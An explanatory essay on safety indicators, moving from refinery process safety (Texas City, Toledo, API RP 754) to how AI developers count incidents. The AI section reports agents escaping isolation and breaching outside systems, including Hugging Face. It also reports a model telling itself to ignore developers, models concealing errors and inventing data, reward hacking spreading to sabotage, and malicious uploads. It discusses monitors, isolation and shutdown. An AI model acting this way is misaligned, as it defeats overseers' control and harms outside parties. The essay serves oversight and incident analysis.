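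In the mine data, reports of dangerous events without injury were 67% higher in the year after a fatal accident than would otherwise be expected, but reported injuries did not increase significantly. The mines may have become more dangerous, but it seems at least as likely that people were reporting events they would previously have ignored, or that inspectors were watching more closely. If so, a low count of such events in an ordinary year partly reflects underreporting.

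A target of zero injuries could create more pressure, because a single report is enough to miss it. The effect of such targets is hard to establish by comparing companies. Sherratt and Dainty tried to assess "zero harm" policies by comparing rates of major and fatal accidents. A critique, *zero harm safety management and safety differently*, objects that they had no evidence of how companies with these policies managed their most serious risks. Sherratt and Dainty therefore could not separate the effects of the policy from those of companies breaking safety regulations. Their comparison also used severe accidents, which are hard to conceal, so it would reveal little about whether workers were hiding minor ones.

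Auditors can look for suppressed injury reports by checking the share of recorded injuries that kept someone off work. Suppose 8 of the refinery's 30 injuries did. If workers stop reporting 10 of the minor ones, the total falls to 20 and the share of lost-time injuries rises from 27% to 40%. The share would rise just as much if the refinery had prevented 10 minor injuries and no serious ones. An auditor would have to compare the log with clinic visits or interview workers in confidence to find out which had happened.

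Under-reporting also affects the studies. If badly run sites hide more of their injuries, they will look safer than they are, and researchers will underestimate the link between injuries and severe accidents. The true number of injuries could then predict disasters better than these studies suggest, but a company that pays its managers for a low injury rate is unlikely to know that number.

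## How industry has measured process safety since 2006

Oil and chemical companies kept the injury rate after Texas City, but many added measures of leaks and barriers. In 2006 HSE, the British regulator that had investigated Grangemouth, and a chemical industry trade association jointly published an influential guide to choosing such measures, *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254). Following the guide is voluntary. HSE thought too many companies discovered that a barrier had deteriorated only when an accident happened, often to the surprise of senior managers who had sincerely believed it was working.

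### HSE's six steps

1. **Put somebody in charge.** One person promotes the work, and senior managers take part because they will have to act on the results.
2. **List what can go wrong.** Staff write down how a major accident could happen, using past incidents, near misses and workers' concerns.
3. **List the barriers and give each a lagging indicator.** Staff agree on what each barrier should achieve, then count the times it fails to do so.
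4. **Give each barrier one or two leading indicators.** These measure whether people are doing the work that keeps the barrier effective. Managers set a limit for each indicator, beyond which they will step in. HSE advises against leaving that choice to the person who does the work.
5. **Collect and report the figures.** HSE recommends a single sheet for managers, and says that most companies already have the data for other purposes.
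6. **Review the indicators** every few years, because plants, staff and hazards change.

HSE illustrates the method with a site that stores chemicals in 160 large tanks. Each barrier gets no more than three indicators, because busy managers soon lose interest in a long list.

Pairing the indicators helps managers find out what is wrong. If staff test every alarm on time but alarms still fail in use, the tests probably aren't finding the faults. If tests are late but alarms seldom fail, HSE suggests the company may be measuring something too far from the barrier. It could also have been lucky, particularly if the alarms are rarely needed.

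### The method applied to Texas City

The table applies HSE's method to the tower that overflowed at Texas City. The hazard is operators overfilling the tower with flammable liquid during a start-up.

| Barrier | Lagging indicator | Leading indicator | Texas City's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level gauge and alarm | Instruments that fail in use or in tests | Share of faults repaired on time | Gauge, sight glass and alarm switch all faulty |
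| Start-up procedure | Share of start-ups in which the liquid rises above the gauge's range | Share of procedures reviewed on time | Above the range in over three-quarters of start-ups in five years |
| Trained staff | Start-ups that go wrong through lack of skill or experience | Share of start-ups with two board operators and an experienced supervisor | One operator and no experienced supervisor on the day |
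| Relief valves and drum | Releases from the drum | Share of relief studies completed on time | Eight earlier incidents; one study 13 years overdue |

Every row in the table would have given managers a reason to act before March 2005, and most of the information was already in the refinery's records. But the method depends on the second step, and staff at Texas City had dismissed overfilling as not credible. A team that left overfilling off the list would have had no reason to count high levels. HSE's advice to look at past incidents might have corrected the mistake, although operators weren't reporting the high levels.

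Companies told HSE that process safety indicators had made them more confident in their controls and helped them find weaknesses before they led to costly incidents. This is weak evidence, because a company can't easily know which accidents it has avoided.

### The American standard

In March 2007 the CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the United Steelworkers to lead development of a national standard for process safety indicators. It wanted some of the indicators to be suitable for nationwide public reporting. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an engineering body, published definitions that December, and these became the basis of the standard, according to CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics*. Keim of API later testified that the standard, Recommended Practice 754 (RP 754), won formal approval on 13 April 2010, which was a week before the Deepwater Horizon blowout.

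The union had left the drafting committee by then, objecting that the industry dominated it. The CSB also thought the committee too narrow. Its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) noted that the committee had no regulators, community leaders, environmental groups or scientific experts, although API had invited a wide range of people to join. The CSB nevertheless accepted the standard in October 2022, after API published a third edition, and closed the recommendation as an "acceptable alternative".

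RP 754 has four tiers:

- **Tier 1:** losses of containment with the most serious consequences.
- **Tier 2:** losses of containment with lesser consequences.
- **Tier 3:** challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve opening.
- **Tier 4:** the company's own checks on its barriers and management, such as overdue inspections, the results of equipment tests, training and emergency drills.

Tiers 1 and 2 are for public reporting, and Tiers 3 and 4 are for internal use. Companies choose their own Tier 4 indicators. API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) gives the thresholds for the public tiers under the third edition. An event belongs in a tier if it meets any one of that tier's criteria. The table shows the main criteria.

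| Consequence of the release | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to an employee or contractor | Death or time off work | Recordable injury |
| Direct cost of a fire or explosion | $100,000 or more | $2,500 or more |
| Officials tell the community to evacuate or shelter | Any case | – |
| Flammable gas released outdoors within an hour | 500 kg or more | 50 kg or more |
| Highly flammable liquid released outdoors within an hour | 1,000 kg or more | 100 kg or more |
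| Most toxic class of material released outdoors within an hour | 5 kg or more | 0.5 kg or more |

The gas leak at Anacortes in 2006 did not count towards the refinery's injury rate. Under the current thresholds it would be a Tier 1 event, because it released 27,000 pounds of gas, almost 25 times the minimum.

Most of the overfilled start-ups at Texas City would not have been counted in the public tiers, because a tower can be far too full without leaking. Only Tier 3 or 4 indicators could have recorded the repeated overfilling, and only if the refinery had chosen to measure it.

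API calculates a rate for each public tier the same way as an injury rate, so a site with two Tier 1 events and 4 million hours of work has a Tier 1 rate of 0.1. Hours worked are a poor measure of how much dangerous material a plant handles. If the site hired more office staff, its rate would fall even if it leaked just as often. API chose hours as a compromise, partly because companies already had the figures.

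The simple count also gives an explosion that kills 15 people the same weight as a steam leak that keeps one worker at home for a day. In the third edition, API made companies give each Tier 1 event a severity score as well, which should help separate the two.

Offshore companies have a similar guide from the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP). IOGP revised it to match the 2016 edition of RP 754, according to SPE's *Revised Report From IOGP Focuses on Process-Safety KPIs*. The guide covers leading and lagging indicators of the barriers against major incidents. Leading indicators are especially important in drilling because a crew can respond dangerously slowly to a kick and still close the well before anything escapes.

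### Serious releases are also rare

A single refinery may have too few Tier 1 events for the count to reveal much. Suppose it averages two a year. If its risk doubles, it can expect four, but it still has about a 24% chance of reporting two or fewer the next year. A company with five refineries that each average two would expect ten events a year, but chance alone could easily produce six one year and fourteen the next.

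Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, had already argued that the important question is whether an event happens often enough to give a meaningful rate over the period that managers care about. A regulator can use deaths to judge a whole industry, but one site may go for years without any. Explosions are likewise too rare to measure process safety at one refinery, but leaks may be common enough. For example, the rise in recorded leaks at Texas City from 2002 to 2004 was far too large to be due to chance.

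HSE used similar reasoning in its tank example. It rejected a count of fires caused by faulty electrical equipment because such fires should be very rare.

BP's auditors in 2004, and in places Baker and colleagues, had criticised the company for relying on lagging indicators. Hopkins thought this criticism missed the main fault of BP's injury rate, which was that it measured personal safety. The most prominent proposal from Baker and colleagues was itself a lagging indicator, a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and injuries from process accidents.

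He found the boundary between leading and lagging indicators unclear even in HSE's guide, and distinguished three measures of an alarm system:

- the share of alarm tests that staff carry out on time
- the share of alarms that fail when tested
- the number of alarms that fail when needed

Managers need to know the results of alarm tests as well as whether the tests took place, because a plant can test on time and find many broken alarms, or fall behind on testing while every alarm works. It is also much safer to discover a broken alarm during a test than while a tower is filling.

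The debate over labelling indicators as leading or lagging has continued. Mazri (2024) argued in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging* that process safety indicators should go beyond the question of timing. *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator*, a paper for a conference on chemical hazards, argued that lagging indicators are undervalued, since a near miss is itself a barrier failure. It also reported that most companies now used process safety indicators in some form, partly because British regulators expected them to.

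Some warnings, such as the icy pipes at Longford, are too unusual to be counted. Hopkins advises reporting and investigating them without trying to turn them into a performance measure.

### Classifying and managing the numbers

Companies classify their own events, and API's rules leave them some discretion. They can choose between two systems for classifying materials, and can use either a laboratory analysis or the supplier's safety data sheet. API asks them to be consistent, which prevents them from choosing whichever method gives the better answer each time. But the classification still depends on an estimate of how much gas escaped. If the estimate is 480 kg instead of 520 kg, a Tier 1 event becomes a Tier 2 event.

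Estimating the cost of a fire involves similar judgement. Companies count repairs and clean-up but leave out lost production, fines and engineers' assessments of the damage. The trade magazine Chemical Processing reported that API also raised the cost at which a fire or explosion counts as Tier 1, from $25,000 to $100,000. A fire that caused $50,000 of damage would therefore have moved from Tier 1 to Tier 2, so a company could report fewer Tier 1 events without having fewer fires. Adding the two tiers together largely avoids this problem.

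API asks companies to submit their figures each year and publishes totals for American refineries. Readers can't tell from a total which refineries are getting worse, so the totals provide only part of what the CSB wanted from public reporting. The totals could also rise or fall because the thresholds or the participating companies changed, even if safety did not.

Testing whether fewer Tier 1 and Tier 2 events mean fewer disasters is as hard as testing the link between injuries and disasters, because both require data on dozens of disasters.

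The case for counting releases therefore rests mainly on how explosions happen. Flammable material usually has to escape before it can form a cloud and explode, so a refinery that halves its large releases has probably reduced its risk of an explosion. But the risk could fall by much less than half if the releases it prevented were the ones least likely to ignite.

Managers can manipulate these measures too if their pay depends on them. A release of half a tonne of gas is harder to hide than a sprained wrist, but Tier 4 indicators are easier to adjust. A manager can improve the share of inspections done on time by extending deadlines or inspecting the easy equipment first. The "check the box" habit that consultants found at Texas City would satisfy an indicator that counts completed tasks. Hopkins's second measure, the share of equipment that fails its tests, is harder to manipulate with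 paperwork, but rewarding a low failure rate would encourage lenient tests.

Leading indicators are also hard to compare between companies. In a survey by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), companies interpreted some of these indicators differently. A manager can still use such an indicator to track one plant over time, as long as its definition stays the same.

### The 2022 fire at Toledo

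On 20 September 2022, two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, died in a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) put the damage at about $597 million, including loss of use. The fire was the largest fatal accident at a BP-operated refinery since Texas City, and both began with an overfilled tower.

A leak that morning had forced operators to shut down part of the refinery. Liquid naphtha, a flammable product of crude oil, built up elsewhere, and an operator opened a valve that sent it to a tower handling only vapour at the time. The tower overflowed through a bypass pipe into a drum that normally held fuel gas. The drum then overflowed towards the furnaces and boilers. The brothers tried to drain the drum as quickly as possible, as the control room had asked, and released naphtha onto the ground. The naphtha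 formed a vapour cloud, which ignited.

The refinery had a warning in 2019, when operators opened the same valve during an upset and naphtha flowed through the same bypass into the same drum. One level instrument showed the drum was full, while another stayed at about 65%. Operators drained the drum without releasing naphtha onto the ground, and no vapour cloud formed. The event may not have counted in either public tier, depending on how the refinery classified the liquid that went into a sewer.

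BP's investigators recommended only two actions, both to stop other equipment from plugging in cold weather. Neither was meant to stop naphtha from overflowing into the drum. An indicator that counted completed investigations, or actions closed on time, could still have given BP a perfect score.

The refinery had also considered a control that would close the valve automatically when the tower was too full, but had not installed it. It relied partly on operators to intervene, but they received 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, or about 52 every ten minutes. The CSB considers more than 10 in ten minutes too many for a person to handle effectively.

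The refinery judged its alarm system by the average number of alarms per ten minutes over a month. In a 30-day month, those 3,712 alarms add less than one to that average, so it could look acceptable even when operators had spent 12 hours overwhelmed. The CSB recommended that the refinery measure the length and peak of each flood of alarms, a good example of matching an indicator to the hazard.

Other companies responded to Texas City more thoroughly than BP. ExxonMobil developed a tool for assessing the risk of overfilling, applied it to about 500 vessels, and found that 30% needed some improvement. In December 2005, nine months after Texas City, BP overfilled another tower, this time at its Whiting refinery, when a newly installed level instrument failed.

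In 2007, Baker and colleagues reported a weak safety culture at BP's Toledo refinery, where hourly workers widely believed that production came before process safety. They called for regular surveys at each refinery, but BP later told the CSB that it knew of no assessment of process safety culture at Toledo since theirs.

A single accident, such as the Toledo fire, does not show that process safety indicators or injury rates are useless. BP went 17 years without another refinery accident as deadly as Texas City, which is mildly encouraging. But the number of refineries it operated in the United States fell from five to three over that time, and such accidents are rare enough that luck could explain much of this record.

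The Toledo fire is stronger evidence that measuring a problem isn't enough. People there had seen the drum overfill, recorded the faulty reading and identified a control that could have helped. Better indicators might have kept managers aware of the problem, but someone would still have had to decide to install the control.

### Progress by 2025

In March 2025, the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* reported that 25 of the agency's 26 Texas City recommendations were closed. API had issued new guidance to keep lightweight trailers out of hazardous areas and to limit working hours. It had also revised its standard on pressure relief to require safer alternatives, such as flares, where a release to the open air could cause a vapour cloud explosion.

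BP's board had adopted several measures missing from its reports before 2005. It was tracking fires and explosions, losses of containment, releases of flammable gas, oil spills, and overdue inspections and tests. The CSB closed its recommendation to the board about process safety indicators in 2013.

A closed recommendation means that the CSB was satisfied with the response, which may have covered only one site. After the Texas City disaster, the CSB recommended that the refinery there use control-room displays that compare the flow into and out of a vessel, and automatic controls to prevent overfilling. The refinery's response closed the recommendation. The equipment that overflowed at Toledo in 2022 had neither safeguard.

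The CSB can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but it was still following them up in January 2026. That month it closed nine more from various investigations and had 114 of 1,027 still open, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2026).

Only one Texas City recommendation was still open at the time of the 2025 review. In it, the CSB asked OSHA to require companies to assess the effect on process safety before they reorganise, reduce staff or cut budgets. The CSB rated OSHA's response unacceptable. BP had made no such assessment before its cuts at Texas City, and the CSB believes the explosion would have been less likely if it had.

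## What AI developers count, and whether the oil industry's lesson applies

AI developers face a measurement problem much like BP's. Their systems make small, easily counted mistakes every day, but the accidents developers worry about most are rare or have never happened. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, sat on the panel that BP set up after Texas City. She also helped develop a hazard analysis method that a researcher has since applied to advanced AI.

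### Process safety applied to AI

The method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for dangerous interactions between people, software and equipment as well as for parts that might break. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried it on an imaginary AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser. The agent does research inside an AI company, and the accident to prevent is a leak of the company's code. The analysis has four steps:

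1. **List the losses and the hazards that could lead to them.** One hazard is the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders. Another is the agent opening a channel of communication that nobody authorised.
2. **Draw a diagram of who or what controls what.** It includes staff and monitoring software as well as the agent.
3. **Ask how each control action could be dangerous.** For example, staff might fail to shut the agent down, shut it down needlessly, do it too late or leave it off for too long.
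4. **Work out what could cause each of these errors.**

Mylius found that developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but described no systematic way of finding hazards. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), one such method, need not take much staff time. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used it to find defects in a software service. They thought that finding the defects at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though that is easier to say in hindsight.

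In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They argue that developers often treat a good score on a benchmark, a standard set of tests, as evidence of safety, although safety also depends on staff, incentives and the way people use the model. One of their examples is a model for allocating care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used the cost of each patient's care to estimate how ill the patient was. Black patients spent much less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure was causing it.

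BP likewise used its injury rate, a number it already had, as a proxy for the risk of an explosion. That parallel is an inference from Kroll and colleagues' argument, as is any match between a particular AI failure and a refinery event.

### What the published figures show

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In October the figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%. If each model answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, Astra would give about 12 wrong answers and Argon about one. This is useful to somebody choosing a model to look up facts, but it is not evidence about what either model would do with access to a company's computers.

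Developers also test how often a model gives harmful replies and how often people can trick it into giving them. A low success rate is less reassuring if attackers can keep trying. If safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, somebody who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A simple rate also counts an insulting reply the same as instructions for making a weapon, just as the injury rate counts a stitched cut the same as a lost arm.

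Tests of agents come closer to the major hazards. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of a safety report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a failure rate of 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview on one test, compared with 25.0% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. On a different test, of destructive actions while writing software, Mythos Preview's rate was 18–25%, compared with 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both results suggest improvement, but Mythos Preview looks nearly perfect on the first test and quite dangerous on the second.

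Anthropic monitored actual use and found that Mythos Preview got round a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, which could still mean almost 100 in every million. As with refinery leaks, the total matters as well as the rate, because any one case could be serious.

Two public collections cover AI incidents more broadly. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit cases, mostly from news reports, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news reports automatically. Both are good for learning what kinds of harm occur, but they can't give an incident rate because they don't count how much people use AI. If reported incidents doubled while use tripled, the rate would fall by a third. Both collections also depend on publicity. Journalists can find a fake video of a politician on their own, but they will seldom learn of an agent that broke out of a test environment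 unless the developer discloses it.

### Waymo's injury record

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has much better statistics than the general AI developers. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). This is good evidence that the cars injure fewer people in ordinary driving.

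The evidence on deaths is weaker because deaths are rare. American drivers average roughly one death per 100 million miles, or about 2.7 per 270 million. A company no safer than that would still have about a 25% chance of one death or none over that distance.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them with no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

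Waymo said the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so, like the three incidents at Grangemouth, they would not have raised its injury rate. They also do not refute the 82% figure, because a car can be much safer than a human driver on most trips and still handle a road closure badly. The regulator acted on events that had hurt nobody. Regulators might have been able to do the same at American refineries if companies had been required to submit their near-miss logs.

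Injury crashes are probably a better guide to Waymo's major risks than falls were to BP's. People on the road mostly die one or two at a time, in crashes much like those that cause injuries. But Waymo's cars all run similar software, so a fault could affect many of them at once, and years of low injury rates would give little warning of it.

### Separating failures by kind

A wrong answer from a chatbot is like a minor injury, since it is common and usually affects one person. An agent acting outside its permitted environment is like a loss of containment. It may do no harm, but many of the accidents developers fear would have to start that way.

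In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the models accessed limited private data and that OpenAI called the event its most severe of this kind.

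By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Fried and Sabin describe six of them, which give an idea of the range. The table lists some of those six alongside other AI failures.

| Kind of failure | Example | Closest match at a refinery |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | A chatbot invents a fact | Minor injury |
| False record | A model in training tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data | Faulty level gauge |
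| Weakened safeguard | A model added directions to its own notes to ignore its developers' messages | Disabled alarm |
| Action outside the permitted environment, with little harm | Agents put a file on a public site despite instructions to keep their work local | Small leak |
| Intrusion into another organisation's systems | The Hugging Face incident | Large release that does not ignite |

In four of the six cases, agents went outside their permitted environment or tried to. In one of these, the agent looked for credentials nobody had given it, then made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. The same event can therefore belong in two rows.

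*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a later group of cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards. A count of serious incidents made in the meantime would have been reassuringly low because it would have missed these two.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups its cases into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching restricted data, and bypassing the limits of a tool for reading web pages. In all four, the actions exceeded what somebody had permitted, so they are closer to leaks than to minor injuries. Anthropic said the cases found so far had minimal effects, and it considers them much less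 severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. This distinction is similar to the one between the tiers oil companies use for releases.

Oil companies can grade a release by its weight, but AI developers have no common unit. They might grade an incident by how many outside systems an agent reached and what it was able to do there. This scheme would not cover some severe accidents. For example, if a model helped a terrorist make a weapon, nothing would have escaped, and the model would have done what its user asked.

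The number of published cases cannot yet show whether agents are becoming more or less dangerous. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a procedure that lets any employee flag a possible case. The company promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Better reporting would raise the count even if the models had not changed, and it may have raised the count of leaks at Texas City in the same way.

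Anthropic's search for its own incidents shows how much a count depends on where people look. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did during a task) from hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, in which models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up among them in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no further cases as severe.

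The first three incidents involved six test runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts in the original scan. All four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts in the wider search. The second rate is far lower because most of those transcripts came from tasks in which a model had little opportunity to attack anyone. A rate of leaks per hour worked has the same weakness, because it includes hours spent on work with little risk of a leak.

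### Measures of barriers

Some developers now publish information about the barriers themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, released on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to public release. According to a Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring while training a model, because it does not think it can yet trust the model to behave well. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation.

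If three layers of isolation each stopped 99% of attempts to get out and failed independently, only one attempt in a million would get through all three. But layers can share a weakness, such as a mistake the same engineer made in setting up each of them. The gauge, the sight glass and the alarm at Texas City were all out of order because nobody had maintained them properly. OpenAI therefore has its strongest models continually try to break the isolation, much like testing an alarm before anyone needs it.

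OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In an earlier incident, on 20 September, an agent in training gained limited internet access. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to check it three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. Most of the delay came between the check and the halt, and stopping the model faster after an order would not have shortened that part. Mylius had listed this kind of late shutdown as a hazard a year before.

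OpenAI has another rule that addresses this delay more directly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company halts a process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false. In September the rule either did not apply or did not work. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

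The method that HSE, the British regulator, recommends to chemical companies would lead to measures like those in the last column of the table.

| Barrier | What developers have published | What would show whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | OpenAI tests it continually | Share of tests in which a model gets out |
| Monitoring | OpenAI monitors all use of its most advanced models in research | Share of planted violations that monitors detect |
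| Shutdown | 35 seconds from order to halt | Time from first alert to halt, in drills and real events |
| Testing before release | Results in safety reports | Share of serious failures in use that the tests had predicted |

Most of these need no new technology. Mylius's imaginary company, for instance, regularly tests its monitors with artificial attacks. Anthropic has published some results about its own barriers. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported various errors in how the company had set up isolated environments. Models used some of these errors but did not compromise any outside system. The number of such errors per 1,000 environments would be a good indicator, because the company could correct them before an accident. Anthropic also introduced software that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends its task and alerts a person.

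Developers' earlier safety policies often depend on what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that these policies included commitments to halt development if a model gained dangerous abilities before the company had suitable protections. Testing a model's abilities is like measuring how much propane a site stores. It helps a company decide how strong its barriers should be, but the company also has to check whether the barriers work.

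A safety case would bring such evidence together in a structured argument that a particular activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats this as a goal to work towards and acknowledges that AI developers will find it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. Developers could also treat a safety case as a form to fill in, as staff at Texas City did when they marked a trailer study as complete without examining the main hazard.

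Outside evaluators with enough access could check whether an AI company's indicators match what its staff see. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations, which can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. BP's panel made a similar check of its refineries, but only after the Texas City explosion had killed 15 people.

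### Reporting required by law

OpenAI has published a framework explaining how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has been in force since January 2026, according to TensorFeed, and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. As enacted, the law defines most of these by harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. One category requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

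The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it also defines by their consequences. The consequences include deaths, serious damage to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Under both definitions, an agent could repeatedly leave its permitted environment without causing a reportable incident, provided nobody got hurt and nothing important broke. American regulators similarly had incomplete information about near misses at refineries. OpenAI goes further under its voluntary policy, investigating any breach of its safeguards whether or not it caused harm. But Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit standards for disclosure. Until it has one, a company may disclose more incidents than its competitors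 simply because it is more honest.

### When one model causes both small and large failures

Falls and explosions at a refinery involve different equipment, but the same AI model can answer a customer's question about a bill and later act as an agent with access to the company's accounts. If its training has made it careless or deceptive, it might behave that way in both jobs. Small failures would then be better evidence about large ones than falls are about explosions, and the common-cause hypothesis would be more plausible for AI than it was for BP.

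An experiment by Anthropic provides some of the best evidence that minor and serious faults can have a common origin. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes the study, published in November 2025 as *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Researchers trained a model on real programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and it learned to cheat. It also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of these.

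The same study also shows the risk of relying on counts of minor faults. When the researchers gave the model standard safety training based on conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent. A developer who counted only harmful replies would have concluded that the problem was solved, much as someone who looked only at the refinery's new handrails would have missed its corroding pipes.

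OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for long periods. Staff who used it saw failures that the tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. OpenAI found that models that did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in use. This would be expected if small and large failures had a common cause, but most of the failures described were themselves cases of agents getting around restrictions. The result supports using minor failures of this kind to prevent serious ones, as with small and large leaks, but it doesn't show that reducing false answers would have had the same effect.

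OpenAI also replayed a small set of earlier tasks with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It said it had seen no serious breach in the several weeks since it restored access, but that is a short time in which to see a rare event, particularly with limited use.

Anthropic's assessment of its four incidents supports both sides. The company identified two underlying faults: recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It had described milder forms of both in earlier safety reports, so small failures of the same kind did come before the large ones. But its checks before release had not shown that the faults could be this severe. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 outside systems installed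 it.

A model from the same family, Mythos Preview, had failed the test of reckless behaviour only 0.8% of the time. The two models may differ in important ways, and the incident happened under unusual conditions. Still, the low failure rate did not mean that the developer had largely solved the problem.

These results fit Andrew Hale's advice to concentrate on minor incidents in sequences that could end in disaster. An agent that exceeds its permissions is worth investigating even if it harms nobody, because the same kind of action could lead to a disaster. It is much less certain that false answers are a useful warning. A model might guess at facts because its training rewarded guessing in quizzes, and that need not make it reckless with other people's computers. Researchers could check by comparing false-answer rates and boundary violations across many models, although today's leading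 models are few and closely related.

### Differences between AI and refineries

A company cannot choose indicators for its safety barriers until it has identified the hazards they guard against. Engineers have long known how hydrocarbons burn, and a team listing the ways a tower could cause a fire can consult many past fires. AI developers have less knowledge and experience to draw on. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model in a hacking exercise where it had no permitted way to succeed and received mixed signals about whether its surroundings were real. Anthropic has since added such a test and thinks other gaps probably remain.

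Kroll and colleagues doubt that AI is too new for ordinary safety methods. They argue that people usually knew of the hazards before major disasters and failed to act on them, and that surprising behaviour is common in all complex software. The incidents of 2026 partly support this, since they were more like the broken level gauge at Texas City than like something no one could have imagined. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if its test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Fried and Sabin report that, according to many security experts, basic controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents.

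They also raise an objection that applies to barrier indicators in any industry. Components that all work as designed can still interact in ways that cause accidents. The figures for isolation, monitoring and shutdown could therefore all be good even when the system is dangerous. STPA was designed partly to find such interactions, which is a reason to do the analysis before choosing the indicators.

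AI also changes much faster than a refinery. A refinery partway through a ten-year plan to replace its pipes is still dealing with the same pipes. By September 2026, Anthropic had already recreated the situation behind its most serious incident and was using it to test successors to the model responsible. The original model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the successors did so about 30% of the time. By the time a developer has enough data to measure one model's failure rate precisely, it may have stopped using that model. Figures for barriers should stay useful longer, since a company can use the same shutdown system for many models.

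But even a barrier's record may not carry over to the next model. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment so it could post a result on a public site. Earlier models had given up, but this one was more persistent, so the barrier became less effective without deteriorating. By contrast, a relief valve that passed its last test is likely to work next month unless it has rusted or somebody has changed the process, because the properties of propane stay the same.

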